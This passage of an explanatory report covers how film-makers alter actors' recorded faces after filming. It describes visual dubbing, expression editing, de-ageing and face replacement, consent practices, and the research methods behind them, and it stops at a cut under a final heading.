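# Altering actors' facial performances after filming: methods, consent and what audiences notice

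## What does it mean to alter an actor's face after filming?

Film-makers can use computers to change the mouth movements, expression or appearance of an actor's recorded face without filming the actor again. For example, the thriller *Fall* (2022) was shot with 36 uses of one swear word, but the studio, Lionsgate, wanted a PG-13, the American rating that lets children in without an adult. According to TNW's *Inside the AI startup refining Hollywood* (2025), the cast recorded milder words, and software from Flawless, the company of the film's director, Scott Mann, turned their filmed faces into 3D models and rebuilt the mouth movements to fit the new sound. The film kept one swear word and received a PG-13.

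The actors recorded some new lines as audio only. They did not refilm the scenes, so the mouth movements that audiences see on those lines were generated by computer from the actors' own faces. Grace Caroline Currey, one of the leads, could not tell afterwards which of her scenes had changed. PetaPixel's *Deepfake Tech Used to Seamlessly Remove Profanities from Movie* (2022) quotes her as saying that, as far as she knew, "every movement my mouth made in that movie, my mouth made", although that cannot be literally true of the redubbed lines.

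### Where the edit comes in the making of a film

Actors play a scene many times, and each run of the camera is called a take. A director usually films a wide master shot and then repeats the scene from other angles, while the actors try to match what they did in the master. Mann told Jennifer Walden in *Going Deep*, an article for the film editors' magazine *CineMontage*, that this repetition is why one scene takes half a day to a whole day to shoot.

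In post-production, the work done after the shoot, the editor chooses among the takes and joins them, and other people add sound and visual effects. By then somebody has often decided that a line is wrong. The actor can re-record it in a sound studio, but the lips on screen still form the old words, so the editor cuts away to a listener or shows the speaker from behind. If that doesn't work, the production pays for a reshoot, a return to set after the main filming. Rob Hall, who edited *Fall* and now works for Flawless, told Walden that he had cut 15 films and changed about a hundred lines in each. He also believes that audiences take in a line properly only if they see the actor say it. Hall has a product to sell, but editors have long used cutaways, and the drawback he describes isn't new.

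### Four kinds of change

It helps to sort the alterations by what differs on screen.

- Speech: the mouth forms other words, as in *Fall*. Fitting a filmed mouth to new dialogue, in the same language or another, goes by the name of visual dubbing. Changes of timing belong here too, for instance a pause that the editor inserts at the end of a line.
- Expression: the face shows a different feeling, or the same feeling more or less strongly. One way to get there is performance transfer, in which the editor takes the acting from one shot, say a mid-shot where the actor was at their best, and moves it into a close-up.
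- Age: the actor looks younger or older. Robert Zemeckis's *Here* (2024) follows Tom Hanks and Robin Wright through most of their characters' lives.
- Identity: the face on screen becomes somebody else's. When the Australian horror film *Together* opened in mainland China, one man in a gay couple had a woman's face, an edit that, according to Bloomberg's *China Film Edit Alters Gender of Gay Character Via Face Swap* (2025), probably involved AI.

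Computer scientists divide the field in nearly the same way. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists face swapping, attribute editing, reenactment and the synthesis of whole faces from scratch. Facial reenactment changes how a filmed face moves to match another recording or a soundtrack, while keeping the person recognizable. It covers both speech and expression. Face swapping, or face replacement, changes identity. Whole-face synthesis doesn't involve an actor, so it falls outside the subject of this report.

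De-ageing is hard to classify. Its result is attribute editing, because the actor's identity doesn't change, but its method can resemble face replacement. For *Here*, the effects company Metaphysic built its models from frames of Tom Hanks's and Robin Wright's old films and interviews (Pennington, 2024), so the film in effect puts Hanks's younger face over his current one. Metaphysic itself mentions "face replacements and de-ageing" together.

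### How much the actor takes part

None of those four labels indicates how the actor was involved in the change. On *Here*, the actors could watch their altered faces on a live feed with a two-frame delay and adjust their acting to what they saw, according to the magazine Definition (2025). For *Fall*, the actors re-recorded only their voices.

An actor may also sit for a scan, holding expressions while cameras measure the head. Before founding Flawless, Mann tried head scans for dubbing and found the results unconvincing. The word "scan" no longer always means such a session. Flawless computes its advertised "4D scan" from footage already shot, so the actor need not be present or even know about it.

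Actors are less involved when they only approve an edit. Flawless's current tool, DeepEditor, puts a watermark on every altered shot. To get a clean copy, Walden says, an editor must send a formal request, which goes to the production's rights manager and then to everyone whose agreement the shot needs, including the actor. An actor who dislikes the edit can submit a take of their own. However, Mann says that the US screen actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, treats insubstantial changes, and changes made from material the actor has already recorded, as agreed in advance. For these edits, a producer might tell the actor or say nothing. The union's contracts make a separate distinction between a "digital replica" and a "digital alteration".

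Altering an actor's face without telling them is technically easy. In *Text-based Editing of Talking-head Video*, Fried, Tewari and colleagues (2019) used typed text and existing footage to make a woman who had said "spider" on film appear to say "fox". They considered the performer's permission essential before showing such a video widely, but the method works without it. An edit made for one foreign release, like that of *Together*, could be in cinemas before the actor hears of it.

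In motion capture, a similar-looking but different technique, the actor performs to supply movement data, often wearing markers or a head-mounted camera, and artists use the data to animate a fully computer-generated character. Wētā FX did this for the young Will Smith in *Gemini Man* (2019). Its supervisor Joe Letteri told VFX Voice, the Visual Effects Society's magazine, that a neural network helped the studio keep the muscles of the digital face consistent. Actors in such films know during filming that the camera image of their face will not be the final one, whereas the camera image in *Fall* was meant to be final and was changed later.

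### What people mean by "deepfake"

The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. Researchers later broadened its meaning. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) defines a deepfake as "believable media generated by a deep neural network", which covers nearly everything described above, and mentions tweaking actors' performances in post-production as a harmless use. *Deep Learning and Synthetic Media* (Millière, 2022) finds no single clear definition. It separates a narrow sense (face swaps, lip-syncing, and making one head move like another) from a broad one that covers any manipulation of sound or image by deep learning.

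In practice, most researchers define deepfakes more narrowly. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, sorted the definitions in 659 papers. Putting one person's identity onto another appeared in 95.3% of them, and altering someone without changing their identity in only 9.1%; a paper could count under both. Intent to deceive appeared in 94.7%. A language model did the sorting and the researchers checked only 120 doubtful cases by hand, so the percentages are less precise than the decimals suggest. The sample also came from a search for "deepfake", so it would miss dubbing research that avoids the term. Still, sorting errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. *Fall* contains deepfakes under Mirsky and Lee's definition but barely does under the usual one, because the changes didn't give anyone another person's identity and the studio was not trying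 to pass off a false record as real.

People who do this work for films mostly don't call it deepfaking. Zemeckis preferred "digital makeup". Kevin Baillie and Jo Plaete, who supervised the effects on *Here*, said their talk at the SIGGRAPH graphics conference was about "artist-empowering artificial intelligence". *Time-Traveling VFX* (Baillie and Plaete, 2025) also uses "AI-driven de-aging". Tom Graham of Metaphysic said in dot.LA's *A Day in LA With the Deepfake Artists* that the company's work was "sort of beyond" deepfakes. Bilali Mack, of the effects company Alkemy X, says that deepfakes come from machine learning, not visual effects, and that the public confuses the two.

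The obvious reason for avoiding the word is its association with political fraud and pornography made without consent. There may also be a commercial reason. Flawless calls its product "assistive AI" that refines a real performance and does not "generate, replace, or synthesize" one, and in the same set of answers it tells customers that they own the copyright in the result because it derives from a human performance. It is fair to say that the result derives from the actor's performance, but the claim that it isn't generated is hard to square with how the tool works. Walden's article, though favorable, refers throughout to lip movements that DeepEditor generates.

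### The face model

To change an expression and leave the person alone, software needs some way of holding the two apart. The classic device is a face model, a 3D description that stores identity and expression as separate sets of numbers. *3D Morphable Face Models* (2019), a review of the field, traces it to work by Volker Blanz and Thomas Vetter in 1999, who computed their original model from scans of 200 people. The scans give an average face, as a long list of points in space, and a set of typical ways in which faces depart from it. Any particular face is then a sum:

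face shape = average face + identity terms + expression terms

or, written out with the numbers of terms that Fried and colleagues use,

S = S̄ + (a₁I₁ + … + a₈₀I₈₀) + (b₁E₁ + … + b₆₄E₆₄)

Each I and each E is a fixed pattern that shifts every point of the face slightly in some direction. The a's are the amounts of each identity pattern in this person's face, and the b's are the amounts of each expression pattern at this moment. *Learning to Generate Conditional Tri-plane for 3D-aware Expression Controllable Portrait Animation* (2024) counts head size, face outline and jaw shape as identity, set by the a's, and an opening mouth or a blink as expression, set by the b's.

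A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this is useful. It has one identity pattern, one expression pattern and a single measurement, the distance from the tip of the nose to the lower lip, which averages 35 mm. One unit of the identity pattern "long lower face" adds 2 mm, and one unit of the expression pattern "open mouth" adds 10 mm.

| Face | Average | Identity | Expression | Distance |
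| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor A saying "ah" | 35 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 46 mm |
| Actor A saying "m" | 35 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 38 mm |
| Actor B saying "ah" | 35 | −1 × 2 = −2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 41 mm |

The change from the top row to the middle row is a speech edit, in which the lips close and actor A keeps her long jaw. Geometrically, the change from the top row to the bottom row is a face replacement. This sum leaves out the skin, which accounts for much of what makes a face look old. A second formula of the same form handles surface colour.

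In real models, the patterns come from the statistics of the scans. According to the review, they generally have no meaning a person could name, so there may be no single "open mouth" pattern among the 64. Plain addition also makes a given smile move the same points by the same amount on every face, so some researchers use models that multiply the two sets of numbers, which lets the expression vary with the face.

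A film frame is a flat image that doesn't include these numbers, so software has to search for them. It adjusts the model until the face it draws matches the face in the frame, then does the same for the next frame. Fried and colleagues recover 257 numbers per frame: 80 for geometry, 80 for how the skin reflects light, 64 for expression, 27 for the scene's lighting and 6 for the position and angle of the head. To insert a new word, they change the expression numbers, keep those for geometry and skin fixed because the person is the same, and take the head position from the surrounding footage.

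### What a neural renderer learns from footage

Drawing the edited model into the shot would look fake because the model lacks the inside of the mouth and the fine creases of real skin. In traditional computer graphics, artists would have to specify all of these details, down to the material of the teeth and the position of each lamp. Neural rendering learns them from examples. *Advances in Neural Rendering* (2021) describes the aim as finding a mapping from control settings to a finished image. A neural network does this mapping. It is a program with a very large number of adjustable values (75 million in Fried and colleagues' case), which training tunes until the output is right.

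To train the renderer, a neural network, the researchers take an original frame, blank out the lower half of the face, and draw the crude model face into the gap with exactly the expression the person really had. The renderer learns to turn this composite back into the original frame, for every frame of about an hour of footage. Errors around the mouth count ten times as much as errors elsewhere. Two other networks learn to distinguish the output from real film, one using single frames and the other using the change between frames, and the renderer is trained to produce output that both classify as real. Training took 42 hours. To alter a performance, the researchers then draw in an expression the person did not have, and the renderer completes the picture in the same way.

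So the network has learned roughly what this person's lips, teeth and chin look like on camera for a given setting of the controls, but not how she would have played the line. That has to come from somewhere else, such as a new recording, another take or an editor's judgement. Fried and colleagues also had to train a new network for each video.

Some newer systems don't blank out any part of the face. *TBDub* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a dubbing system from the Chinese retail group Alibaba, gives a video generator the whole shot and the new speech, and lets it redraw whatever needs to change. Seeing the complete face and scene should help when a head turns or a hand crosses the mouth. But the generator can also alter things that should stay the same, and the developers list changes to skin texture, face shape, eyes and hair among the failures of the earlier system they built on. An actor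 approving this kind of edit would have to check the whole face against the original, whereas DeepEditor changes only the area below the eyes, so the actor knows where to look.

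## How is a mouth made to speak a line the actor never said?

An edited line needs new sound and new mouth movements. The sound is usually easier to get, because the actor can record the line in a studio or software can imitate the voice. Researchers have taken the movements from another person's face or from older footage of the speaker and, more recently, have used neural networks to predict them from the sound.

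Face2Face, which Justus Thies and colleagues published in 2016, copied a performer's facial movements onto the face in an existing video in real time, as the performer spoke to a camera. Deep Video Portraits (2018) did this with a neural renderer and could also control the head and eyes. When Fried and colleagues compared both with their own method, Face2Face produced ghost images and an unsteady picture. Deep Video Portraits failed when hands or the background moved, because head movement was its only input. Both also needed somebody to perform the line on camera, which is a more basic drawback for an editor.

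### A dialogue edit, step by step

Fried and colleagues' 2019 method starts from typed text and finds the mouth movements for it in footage of the same speaker. Before any edit, software fits the face model to every frame and stores the 257 numbers described above. This takes 110 milliseconds a frame, so an hour of video at 60 frames a second takes about six and a half hours.

Next, the software aligns the soundtrack with the transcript. It splits the words into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and marks when each one starts and stops. The software must do the same for the new line, so the editor supplies a recording of it by the actor or a synthetic voice. The method uses only the timing of that recording, and the video it produces is silent until someone adds the sound.

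The software then searches the footage for mouth movements that fit. It doesn't need exactly the same sounds, because many sounds look alike on the lips. A group of such sounds is called a viseme. For example, m, p and b form one viseme because the lips close for all three, and f and v form another. Fried and colleagues use 16 groups of sounds and one for silence. Matching a sound in the new line with a sound in the footage costs

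mismatch × (length of one sound + length of the other) + 0.0001 × difference in length

The mismatch score is 0 for the same sound, 0.5 for a different sound in the same viseme group and 1 for a different mouth shape. Longer mismatches add a larger penalty because viewers are more likely to notice them. For each piece of footage it uses, the search also adds a penalty of 0.001 divided by the number of sounds in that piece. This favors long pieces, because each join can go wrong. To make a speaker say "french toast", the software took sounds from "fresh", "drenched" and "roast".

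These pieces come from different moments, when the speaker may have been sitting or lit differently, so the software copies only the numbers that describe her expression, not the pictures. It stretches or shortens each piece to fit the new sound and smooths each join over 67 milliseconds, which is short enough to preserve the individual mouth shapes. It also shifts the lighting gradually from its value just before the new words to its value just after them.

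Finally, the renderer fills in the lower face as described earlier, taking 132 milliseconds a frame. It also uses the surrounding picture as input, so the new jaw meets the filmed neck and background in the right place. On a feature film, an effects artist would normally then compare the patch with the rest of the frame and add matching grain, the fine random texture of film or a camera sensor. Without matching grain, the new mouth can look too smooth even if its shape and color are right.

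### Swapping one word

Suppose an actor says "fucking" over ten frames, the studio wants "freaking", and the actor records the new word to fit those frames. At 24 frames a second, each frame lasts about 42 milliseconds. The ten-frame length is invented for this example.

| Frames | Old sound | New sound | Mouth shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | f | f | matches |
| 3 | u | r | differs |
| 4–5 | u | ee | differs |
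| 6–7 | k | k | matches |
| 8 | i | i | matches |
| 9–10 | ng | ng | matches |

Seven of the ten frames already show a suitable mouth. The f matters most because the lower lip visibly meets the upper teeth, whereas the tongue forms k and ng at the back of the mouth, where little shows on camera. Only the vowel is wrong, because the lips have to push forward a little for the r and then spread for the "ee".

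Smoothing the joins also changes frames 2 and 6, because a 67-millisecond transition lasts 1.6 frames, or 0.8 of a frame on each side of a join. The smallest edit therefore changes five frames, about a fifth of a second.

An editor would probably replace more than that. People shape their lips early for the next sound, so the f in "freaking" looks slightly different from the f in the old word. The search might also build the whole word from words elsewhere in the footage, such as "free" and "king", which would change all ten frames.

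The edit is harder if the new word takes twelve frames and the original took ten. Repeating two frames within the word would stretch it by a fifth, and the head and shoulders might visibly pause. Fried and colleagues instead stretch the background footage over the whole sentence. If the sentence lasts three seconds, its 72 frames become 74, a change of less than 3%. But blinks and gestures elsewhere in the sentence can then be up to two frames out of sync with the words.

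### How much footage the software needs

The best results required about an hour of footage of the speaker, but a supporting actor may talk for only a few minutes in a film. This much footage mainly helped the search, which has to find the right sounds in the right order. The renderer needed much less. When Fried and colleagues trained it on 5% of their most difficult video, its average error rose only from 0.018 to 0.021, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search took between ten minutes and two hours for each insertion.

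In *Iterative Text-based Editing of Talking-heads Using Neural Retargeting*, Yao, Fried and colleagues (2020) needed only two or three minutes of footage of the actor because they took the lip movements from a second person. They filmed this speaker for an hour, reading sentences that contain the most common sound combinations of English. The method searches that footage for lip movements that fit the new line, and a small network adapts them to the actor, so the finished mouth looks like the actor's own. After about 17 hours of training for each actor, an edit takes roughly 40 seconds.

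Yao and colleagues also tried their tool on a take from a dialogue scene, in which the actress spoke for only 30 seconds. The mouth fitted the new lines, but the picture was less sharp than in their other examples. The result would have helped a director judge a rewrite, but it was hardly good enough for release. To correct a common fault, lips that fail to close on m, b and p, they inserted a closed mouth for two frames at the start of each sound.

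### Filling a gap in the movement

*FacEDiT* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search with a network that predicts the missing movement from the new speech and the face's movement before and after the edit. The network was trained on about 200 hours of ordinary video of many people, so it needs no training on the actor.

During training, software converts each frame into 75 numbers that describe expression, head rotation and head position. It hides most or all of a sequence, and the network has to fill in the hidden part. The person's actual movements are the right answer. To edit a line, the software hides the stretch that contains the old words, makes the gap longer or shorter if necessary, and gives the network the new speech.

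The network fills the gap by a method called flow matching. In training, the software mixes the real movement with random noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × real movement

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real movement). The network learns to predict the difference between the real movement and the noise. For example, if the true value for an open mouth is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the halfway mixture is 0.2 and the difference to predict is 1.2. To make an edit, the software fills the gap with noise and moves it in small steps in the direction the network predicts. Another program, LivePortrait, then uses the finished numbers to animate the actor's face from the original frames.

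A new stretch of movement has to join the old one without a jump. In each layer of the network, a moment can draw only on movement and sound less than a fifth of a second away, and training penalizes abrupt changes. Kim and colleagues also proposed a test for the seam, which takes three successive frames and computes, for every pixel,

| third frame − 2 × second frame + first frame |

A pixel whose brightness goes 100, 102, 104 scores 0, while one that goes 100, 110, 112 scores 8 because the change was uneven. On a set of 250 edits, FacEDiT averaged 2.42 and the best of the older systems averaged 3.47. Kim and colleagues point out that the older systems were built for other tasks. The gap therefore mostly shows that general lip-sync tools are poorly suited to editing.

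FacEDiT can replace the lip movement alone, but when it edits a line, it hides all 75 numbers, so the network also generates the head movement and the rest of the expression for those words. Fried and colleagues instead took the head movement from the film. An actor who approves a line edit made with FacEDiT might therefore be approving generated head movement and expression as well as the new words.

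### The problem of the old mouth

Visual dubbing can replace everything a character says, so the filmed mouth movements are wrong throughout. Researchers would ideally train a network to correct them using two films of the same person that differ only in the lips, but nobody can perform a shot twice that exactly.

Most systems cover the mouth and train a network to restore it from the original sound. *From Inpainting to Editing* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can fail. The cheeks and jaw outside the covered area still move with the original words, so the network can infer the mouth's shape from them and make little use of the sound. When an editor later supplies a new line, traces of the old one remain. Covering the mouth also removes anything else in that area, such as a shadow or a hand, which the network then has to make up.

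He and colleagues solve this in two stages. They first use a system of the older kind to dub real clips with other speech by the same person, which gives each real clip an artificial copy with different lip movements. They then train a second network to turn the artificial clip back into the real one, using the real clip's sound. Because the target is always real footage, the network doesn't learn to imitate mistakes in the artificial clips. This second network does the final dubbing, working from the uncovered face. Li and colleagues built TBDub on this system, which is called X-Dub.

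*VidDub* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does without the artificial twins. It gives a short extra round of training to a network that can already edit mouths. Of the training clips, 70% keep their original sound, and the network has to reproduce the whole picture. The other 30% get speech from another clip. For these, the network must still reproduce everything outside the mouth, but it is judged on the mouth only by whether the lips fit the new sound. This extra training raised the lip-sync score by 0.83 points on average. Real footage scores 8.7 with its own sound and 1.3 with somebody else's.

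That score comes from SyncNet, a network that measures how well lips match speech, and it should be read with caution. A slower version of VidDub scored 10.2 with replacement speech, well above the real footage. Lips can't fit speech better than those of the person who spoke it, so beyond a certain point the score must be measuring something else, perhaps unusually clear mouth movements. VidDub also had an advantage because its training used a similar network to assess its output. In the same test, X-Dub scored only 5.0 and Wav2Lip, a system from 2020, scored 8.8, although He and colleagues had reported better lip sync for X-Dub than for earlier systems. *From Pixels to Portraits*, a survey by Gowda, Pandey and Gowda (2023, since updated), reports that such measurements often disagree with how good a video looks to people.

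Some researchers dub video without training a model specifically for the task. *SyncEdit* (2026) describes a way to edit existing video with a model that already generates talking people from sound. Its results reportedly match or beat those of systems trained for dubbing.

A translated line may also be longer than the original. In *EditYourself*, Flynn, Paier and colleagues (2026) give the example of "It's stated in our terms and conditions", which takes about 1.1 seconds longer in German. To lengthen a shot, their system, developed largely at the video company Pipio AI, inserts frames of pure noise, which a video generator turns into pictures that connect with the footage on either side. To remove words, it deletes frames and regenerates the neighboring ones. The editor can have it redraw the lips, the face, or the whole head so that it moves with the new speech.

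EditYourself lengthens or shortens footage in steps of eight frames, a third of a second at 24 frames a second. That suits a translated sentence but is too coarse to add the two extra frames needed for a slowly spoken "freaking". The system renders ten seconds of high-definition video in 225 seconds on one H100, a data-center processor.

### What the editor does in DeepEditor

A commercial tool hides this process from the editor. Walden describes how an editor uses Flawless's DeepEditor, which runs in a web browser. The editor chooses the shot to change (the "source media") and the performance to put into it (the "driving data"), which can be a new recording of the actor or a different take. Flawless's computers then generate the new shot, which the company calls a "vub", short for visual dub, and the editor puts it back into the film with ordinary editing software.

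Flawless's editing tool has four quality levels: draft, standard, professional and theatrical. Drafts cost much less than theatrical versions, so an editor can try several wordings before paying for a theatrical version of one. According to TNW's *Hollywood AI pioneer Flawless launches new editing tool* (2025), the output is in 4K, about 4,000 pixels wide.

The editor can then adjust the result with two main controls. One, called Interpolation, runs from 0, the original performance, to 100, the new one, and the editor can change it throughout the shot. Rob Hall of Flawless told Walden that it changes the facial expression and doesn't fade one picture into another, which suggests that it blends the numbers describing each expression. If so, a setting of 50 would put the mouth at 0.4 on a scale of openness when the original is at 0.8 and the new one is at 0. The lips would still be apart, so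 the editor would need a setting close to 100 by the time of an m or a p, which require closed lips. The other control, Scale, makes the mouth movements smaller or bigger, roughly from a whisper to a yell. Hall also suggests playing fast speech at half speed to check the lips.

DeepEditor doesn't change the actor's eyes or body, so the new line has to fit them. Hall checks this by covering the mouth on the screen with his hand. If the eyes and body look right for the new words, he expects the edit to work. "Freaking" would probably pass because the stress falls on the same syllable as in the old word, so a jerk of the head would still come at the right time. A line stressed differently might not pass, even if the lips look convincing.

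### Where the methods fail

In profile, only half of the mouth is visible, so the software has less to track. FacEDiT depends on LivePortrait to read and redraw the face, and Kim and colleagues say it can fail on extreme profiles, quick head turns and faces that are largely covered. Hall told Walden that head pose and lighting don't matter when DeepEditor moves a performance from one shot to another. That may hold for the shots his company has worked on, but it is a broad claim from someone selling the tool. In September 2026, Li and colleagues still listed large head angles and fast movement among the problems of X-Dub.

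The 2019 method of Fried and colleagues fails when a hand covers the mouth, because its renderer replaces the lower face and can't reliably redraw the hand. X-Dub should do better, since it works from the unmasked picture and was trained by He and colleagues on clips with artificial obstructions added. But Li and colleagues found that it was also unreliable when something blocked the mouth, on material that included compressed livestreams. Film footage is usually cleaner, so X-Dub might fail less often on it.

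Altering an actor's mouth can add a beard that wasn't there. In a test by Flynn and colleagues, a man's facial hair had visibly grown after 72 frames, or three seconds at 24 frames a second. The system covered the mouth area in each frame, and most of the clip had no clear view of the lower face to refer to. Supplying views of his lower face from elsewhere in the footage fixed the problem. An editor with plenty of other takes can do this easily, but could easily miss the fault in a short preview.

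Teeth are difficult because they are small and appear only for moments. Li and colleagues describe upper and lower teeth that merge, teeth that flicker and teeth that show through closed lips. These faults are worst when the face is small in the picture. Video generators work on a compressed version of the film. In EditYourself, each unit of that version covers 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames, so a mouth 64 pixels wide is only two units across. Li and colleagues guide their system with a sharp image of the same person's open mouth, which improves how the teeth look but can't add much detail to a face in a wide shot.

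Length is less of a problem than it was. Kim and colleagues tested 52 edits of between 10 and about 40 seconds and found that quality declined gradually with length. The average lip-sync score fell from 6.1 for edits under 20 seconds to 5.2 for those over 30, and the likeness to the original person fell slightly. They consider their testing adequate up to about 30 seconds. In some longer edits, the voice-generation software failed before the face did. Thirty seconds is more than enough for a changed line, but not for a dubbed monologue in a single shot. VidDub handles longer shots in overlapping windows of 81 frames, or 3.4 seconds, and blends each into the next over 17 frames.

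Even a technically clean edit can show the wrong emotion. The search by Fried and colleagues ignores mood, so it could join a cheerful "free" to a miserable "king", and they warn that such a mixture can look uncanny. FacEDiT derives emotion only indirectly, from the speech and the neighboring movement, and gives the editor no separate control over it.

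## How is an expression changed while the words stay the same?

People speak and show feeling with the same muscles. A smile pulls the corners of the mouth outwards, but the vowel in "you" pushes the lips forward, so an actor who says "you" happily does a little of both. An angry actor may open the jaw much wider on a vowel than a calm one. Software that changes the emotion of a spoken line has to reshape the mouth so that it still matches the words. This is harder than a dialogue edit, where a recording of the new line largely determines the mouth shapes. When only the emotion changes, the sound stays the same, and nobody has filmed the actor saying the line in the new mood.

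Editing each frame as a separate photograph doesn't work, because an image editor that makes a face happy may open a mouth that should be closed for an m or a b. Paraperas Papantoniou, Filntisis and colleagues point out in *Neural Emotion Director* (2021) that such an editor may even give the actor somebody else's teeth.

### From a label to a performance

Neural Emotion Director (NED) takes a filmed performance and a label: happy, sad, angry, surprised, afraid, disgusted or neutral. It changes the face to match the label and tries to keep the mouth in time with the original speech. The researchers proposed it for post-production because directors often film many attempts at an emotion even though the words are fixed.

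NED first fits a face model to every frame. It takes the model's 50 expression numbers and adds one for how far the jaw is open, since that number describes most of the movement of speech. It works on ten frames at a time, a third of a second of ordinary video, because emotion shows in how a face moves as well as in its shape.

A network called the translator receives these ten sets of 51 numbers, together with a code of 16 numbers for the desired style. If the editor chooses a label, such as happiness, another network generates a code for it from a random draw, so the same label can give slightly different kinds of happiness. The editor can also supply a clip of someone else, and the software extracts the code from that. The researchers give the example of making Robert De Niro yell the way Al Pacino does.

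The translated numbers define a new 3D face. NED draws it as a color-coded map, adds images of the wrinkles and the position of the pupils, and passes everything to a neural renderer. NED then blends the finished face into the original frame, keeping the filmed background.

The translator learned from two collections of video with emotion labels. Aff-Wild2 contains people filmed in uncontrolled, everyday conditions, and MEAD contains actors who recorded lines in each emotion for research. Training didn't pair up recordings of the same line, so there was no correct answer for the translator to copy. Instead, it had to satisfy four conditions, which counted equally:

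- A second network, trained on real sequences of each emotion, should take the translated sequence for a real one.
- The style code that the software reads back from the result should match the code that went in.
- Translating the result back into its original style should restore the original sequence.
- The jaw should open and close in step with the original jaw.

The last condition uses correlation, which measures whether two series rise and fall together. Suppose the jaw opening over three frames is 0, 0.4 and 0.1 in the original and 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 in the edit. The correlation is perfect, although the mouth now opens about twice as wide. The condition therefore allows the larger jaw movements of an angry performance, but it's a loose test of whether the mouth still matches the words. It doesn't measure the lips, so it can't by itself make them meet on an "m" or round on an "oo".

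The same translator works for any new actor, but the renderer needs training on that actor, typically with 5,000 to 13,000 frames, or about three to seven minutes of film. That footage may not show the actor frightened at all. The researchers therefore first trained one renderer on a mixture of film actors and MEAD performers, then adjusted it to each film actor. They say this carries the MEAD performers' expressiveness over to the film actors. When the system makes Frances McDormand, one of the actors in their tests, look frightened, her expression may therefore come partly from the MEAD performers.

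The results were not good enough for cinema. Fifty viewers gave high marks for realism to 20% of the altered clips of film actors and 93% of the real ones. In a smaller test, viewers could name the intended emotion in only 35% of NED's clips, against 67% of real ones, and they mostly mistook sad faces for angry ones. The system works at 256 by 256 pixels, so the altered face looks blurry against a sharp background. It also doesn't change the voice, so an actor who spoke flatly on set still sounds flat even if the altered face is smiling.

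### Setting the strength

A director rarely wants an actor to be simply "happy", but NED's labels can't specify how strong an emotion should be. *Continuously Controllable Facial Expression Editing in Talking Face Videos* (Sun, Wen and colleagues, 2022) added a setting for each emotion that runs from 0, a neutral face, to 1, the full expression. An editor can set it at a few frames, and the software fills in the values between them.

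Their method edits the skin separately from the shape of the face. The wrinkles and changes of color that a face model misses matter most for subtle negative feelings such as sadness and contempt. For the skin, the software turns the surface of the face into a list of numbers. It averages these lists over many frames of the actor looking, say, sad, and subtracts the average for the same actor looking neutral. The difference is a direction from neutral to sad, and the edit is

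new skin = original skin + strength × direction

A strength of 0.3 moves the skin 30% of the way. A separate network changes the shape, using the same strength.

To keep the mouth matched to the words, Sun and colleagues penalize changes in the gap between the upper and lower lips. The mouth can still slide to one side, as it does in contempt. A heavier penalty gives better lip sync but a milder expression. The penalty is stricter than NED's condition, which would not penalize an edit that doubled the gap.

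Sun and colleagues trained their system separately for each actor, on about 15,000 frames of that person performing eight emotional states, most of them at three strengths. This is a drawback because few productions have such footage of their cast, and recording it would mean another session with the actor, which the edit was supposed to avoid. The advantage is that the skin changes come from the actor's own face.

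The strength setting handles one emotion at a time. *PixelSmile* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers 12 expressions with adjustable strength and can blend them, but only in still images. For video, *Cross-Modal Emotion Transfer for Emotion Editing in Talking Face Video* (2026) describes a method that takes the emotion from a sample of emotional speech and can change it as often as every five frames. An editor could then specify an emotion with speech in a particular tone of voice instead of a word like "angry".

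### Keeping the lips in step

In *Learning Spatial-Temporal Coherent Correlations for Speech-Preserving Facial Expression Manipulation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to preserve speech when changing an expression. They compared recordings of the same person saying the same words in different moods. The overall expressions differed, but the relations between neighboring patches of the face were often similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was between 0.43 and 0.49 for matching patches and close to 0 for patches that didn't match. The similarity was higher when they followed one patch from frame to frame.

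They added this to existing systems, including NED, as a training penalty that grows when an edit disturbs these relations. When the emotion came from a clip of another person, NED's lip-sync error fell from 9.9 to 9.2, a modest improvement of about 7%. Chen and colleagues still call accurate lip sync during vivid emotion an open problem. *Personalized Cross-Modal Emotional Correlation Learning for Speech-Preserving Facial Expression Manipulation* (2026) likewise attributes wrong lip shapes in older systems to a trade-off between strong expression and lip sync.

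### Copying the expression from another performance

Another solution is to have somebody act the new expression on camera. *PerformRecast*, which Liang, Xiong and colleagues at the Chinese entertainment company HUJING published in 2026, is the successor most clearly designed for film. It copies the expression from this recording, called the "driving" video, onto the filmed actor. The paper counts any other change, including in head position, as a failure.

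Its main improvement is in the order of two calculations. LivePortrait, the program that it builds on, works out where each point of the face should be roughly like this:

position = (resting face × head rotation) + expression

PerformRecast rotates the head last:

position = (resting face + expression) × head rotation

Suppose a smile pulls the corner of the mouth 4 mm sideways. If the head turns by 60 degrees, only 2 mm of that movement appears in the image, because the rest is towards or away from the lens. With the old order, the same smile needs different expression numbers at every head angle, so those numbers also depend on how the head is turned. With the new order, the smile turns with the head and its numbers stay the same.

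Liang and colleagues offer two modes. Replacement swaps the actor's expression for the driving performer's, including the mouth, so if the actor is speaking, the driving performer has to say the same words in time with the actor. Enhancement, which suits a shot that is nearly right, adds to the actor's expression only what has changed in the driving performance since its first frame. If the actor's smile is at 0.2 and the driving performer's goes from 0.1 to 0.4, the result is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

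To measure accuracy, Liang and colleagues put recorded expressions on 20 digital humans with identical head movements, which gave them a correct answer for each edit. In replacement mode, the average expression error was 0.50 for PerformRecast, 0.61 for LivePortrait and 0.79 for Act-Two, a commercial product from Runway. Four diffusion systems that they adapted to the task had average errors between 0.66 and 0.80. The ranking is convincing for this test, but most of the other systems were made to animate still portraits, and digital humans are easier to film than real ones. PerformRecast's picture is 512 by 512 pixels, too small for a close-up that fills a cinema screen.

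### Asking for an expression in words

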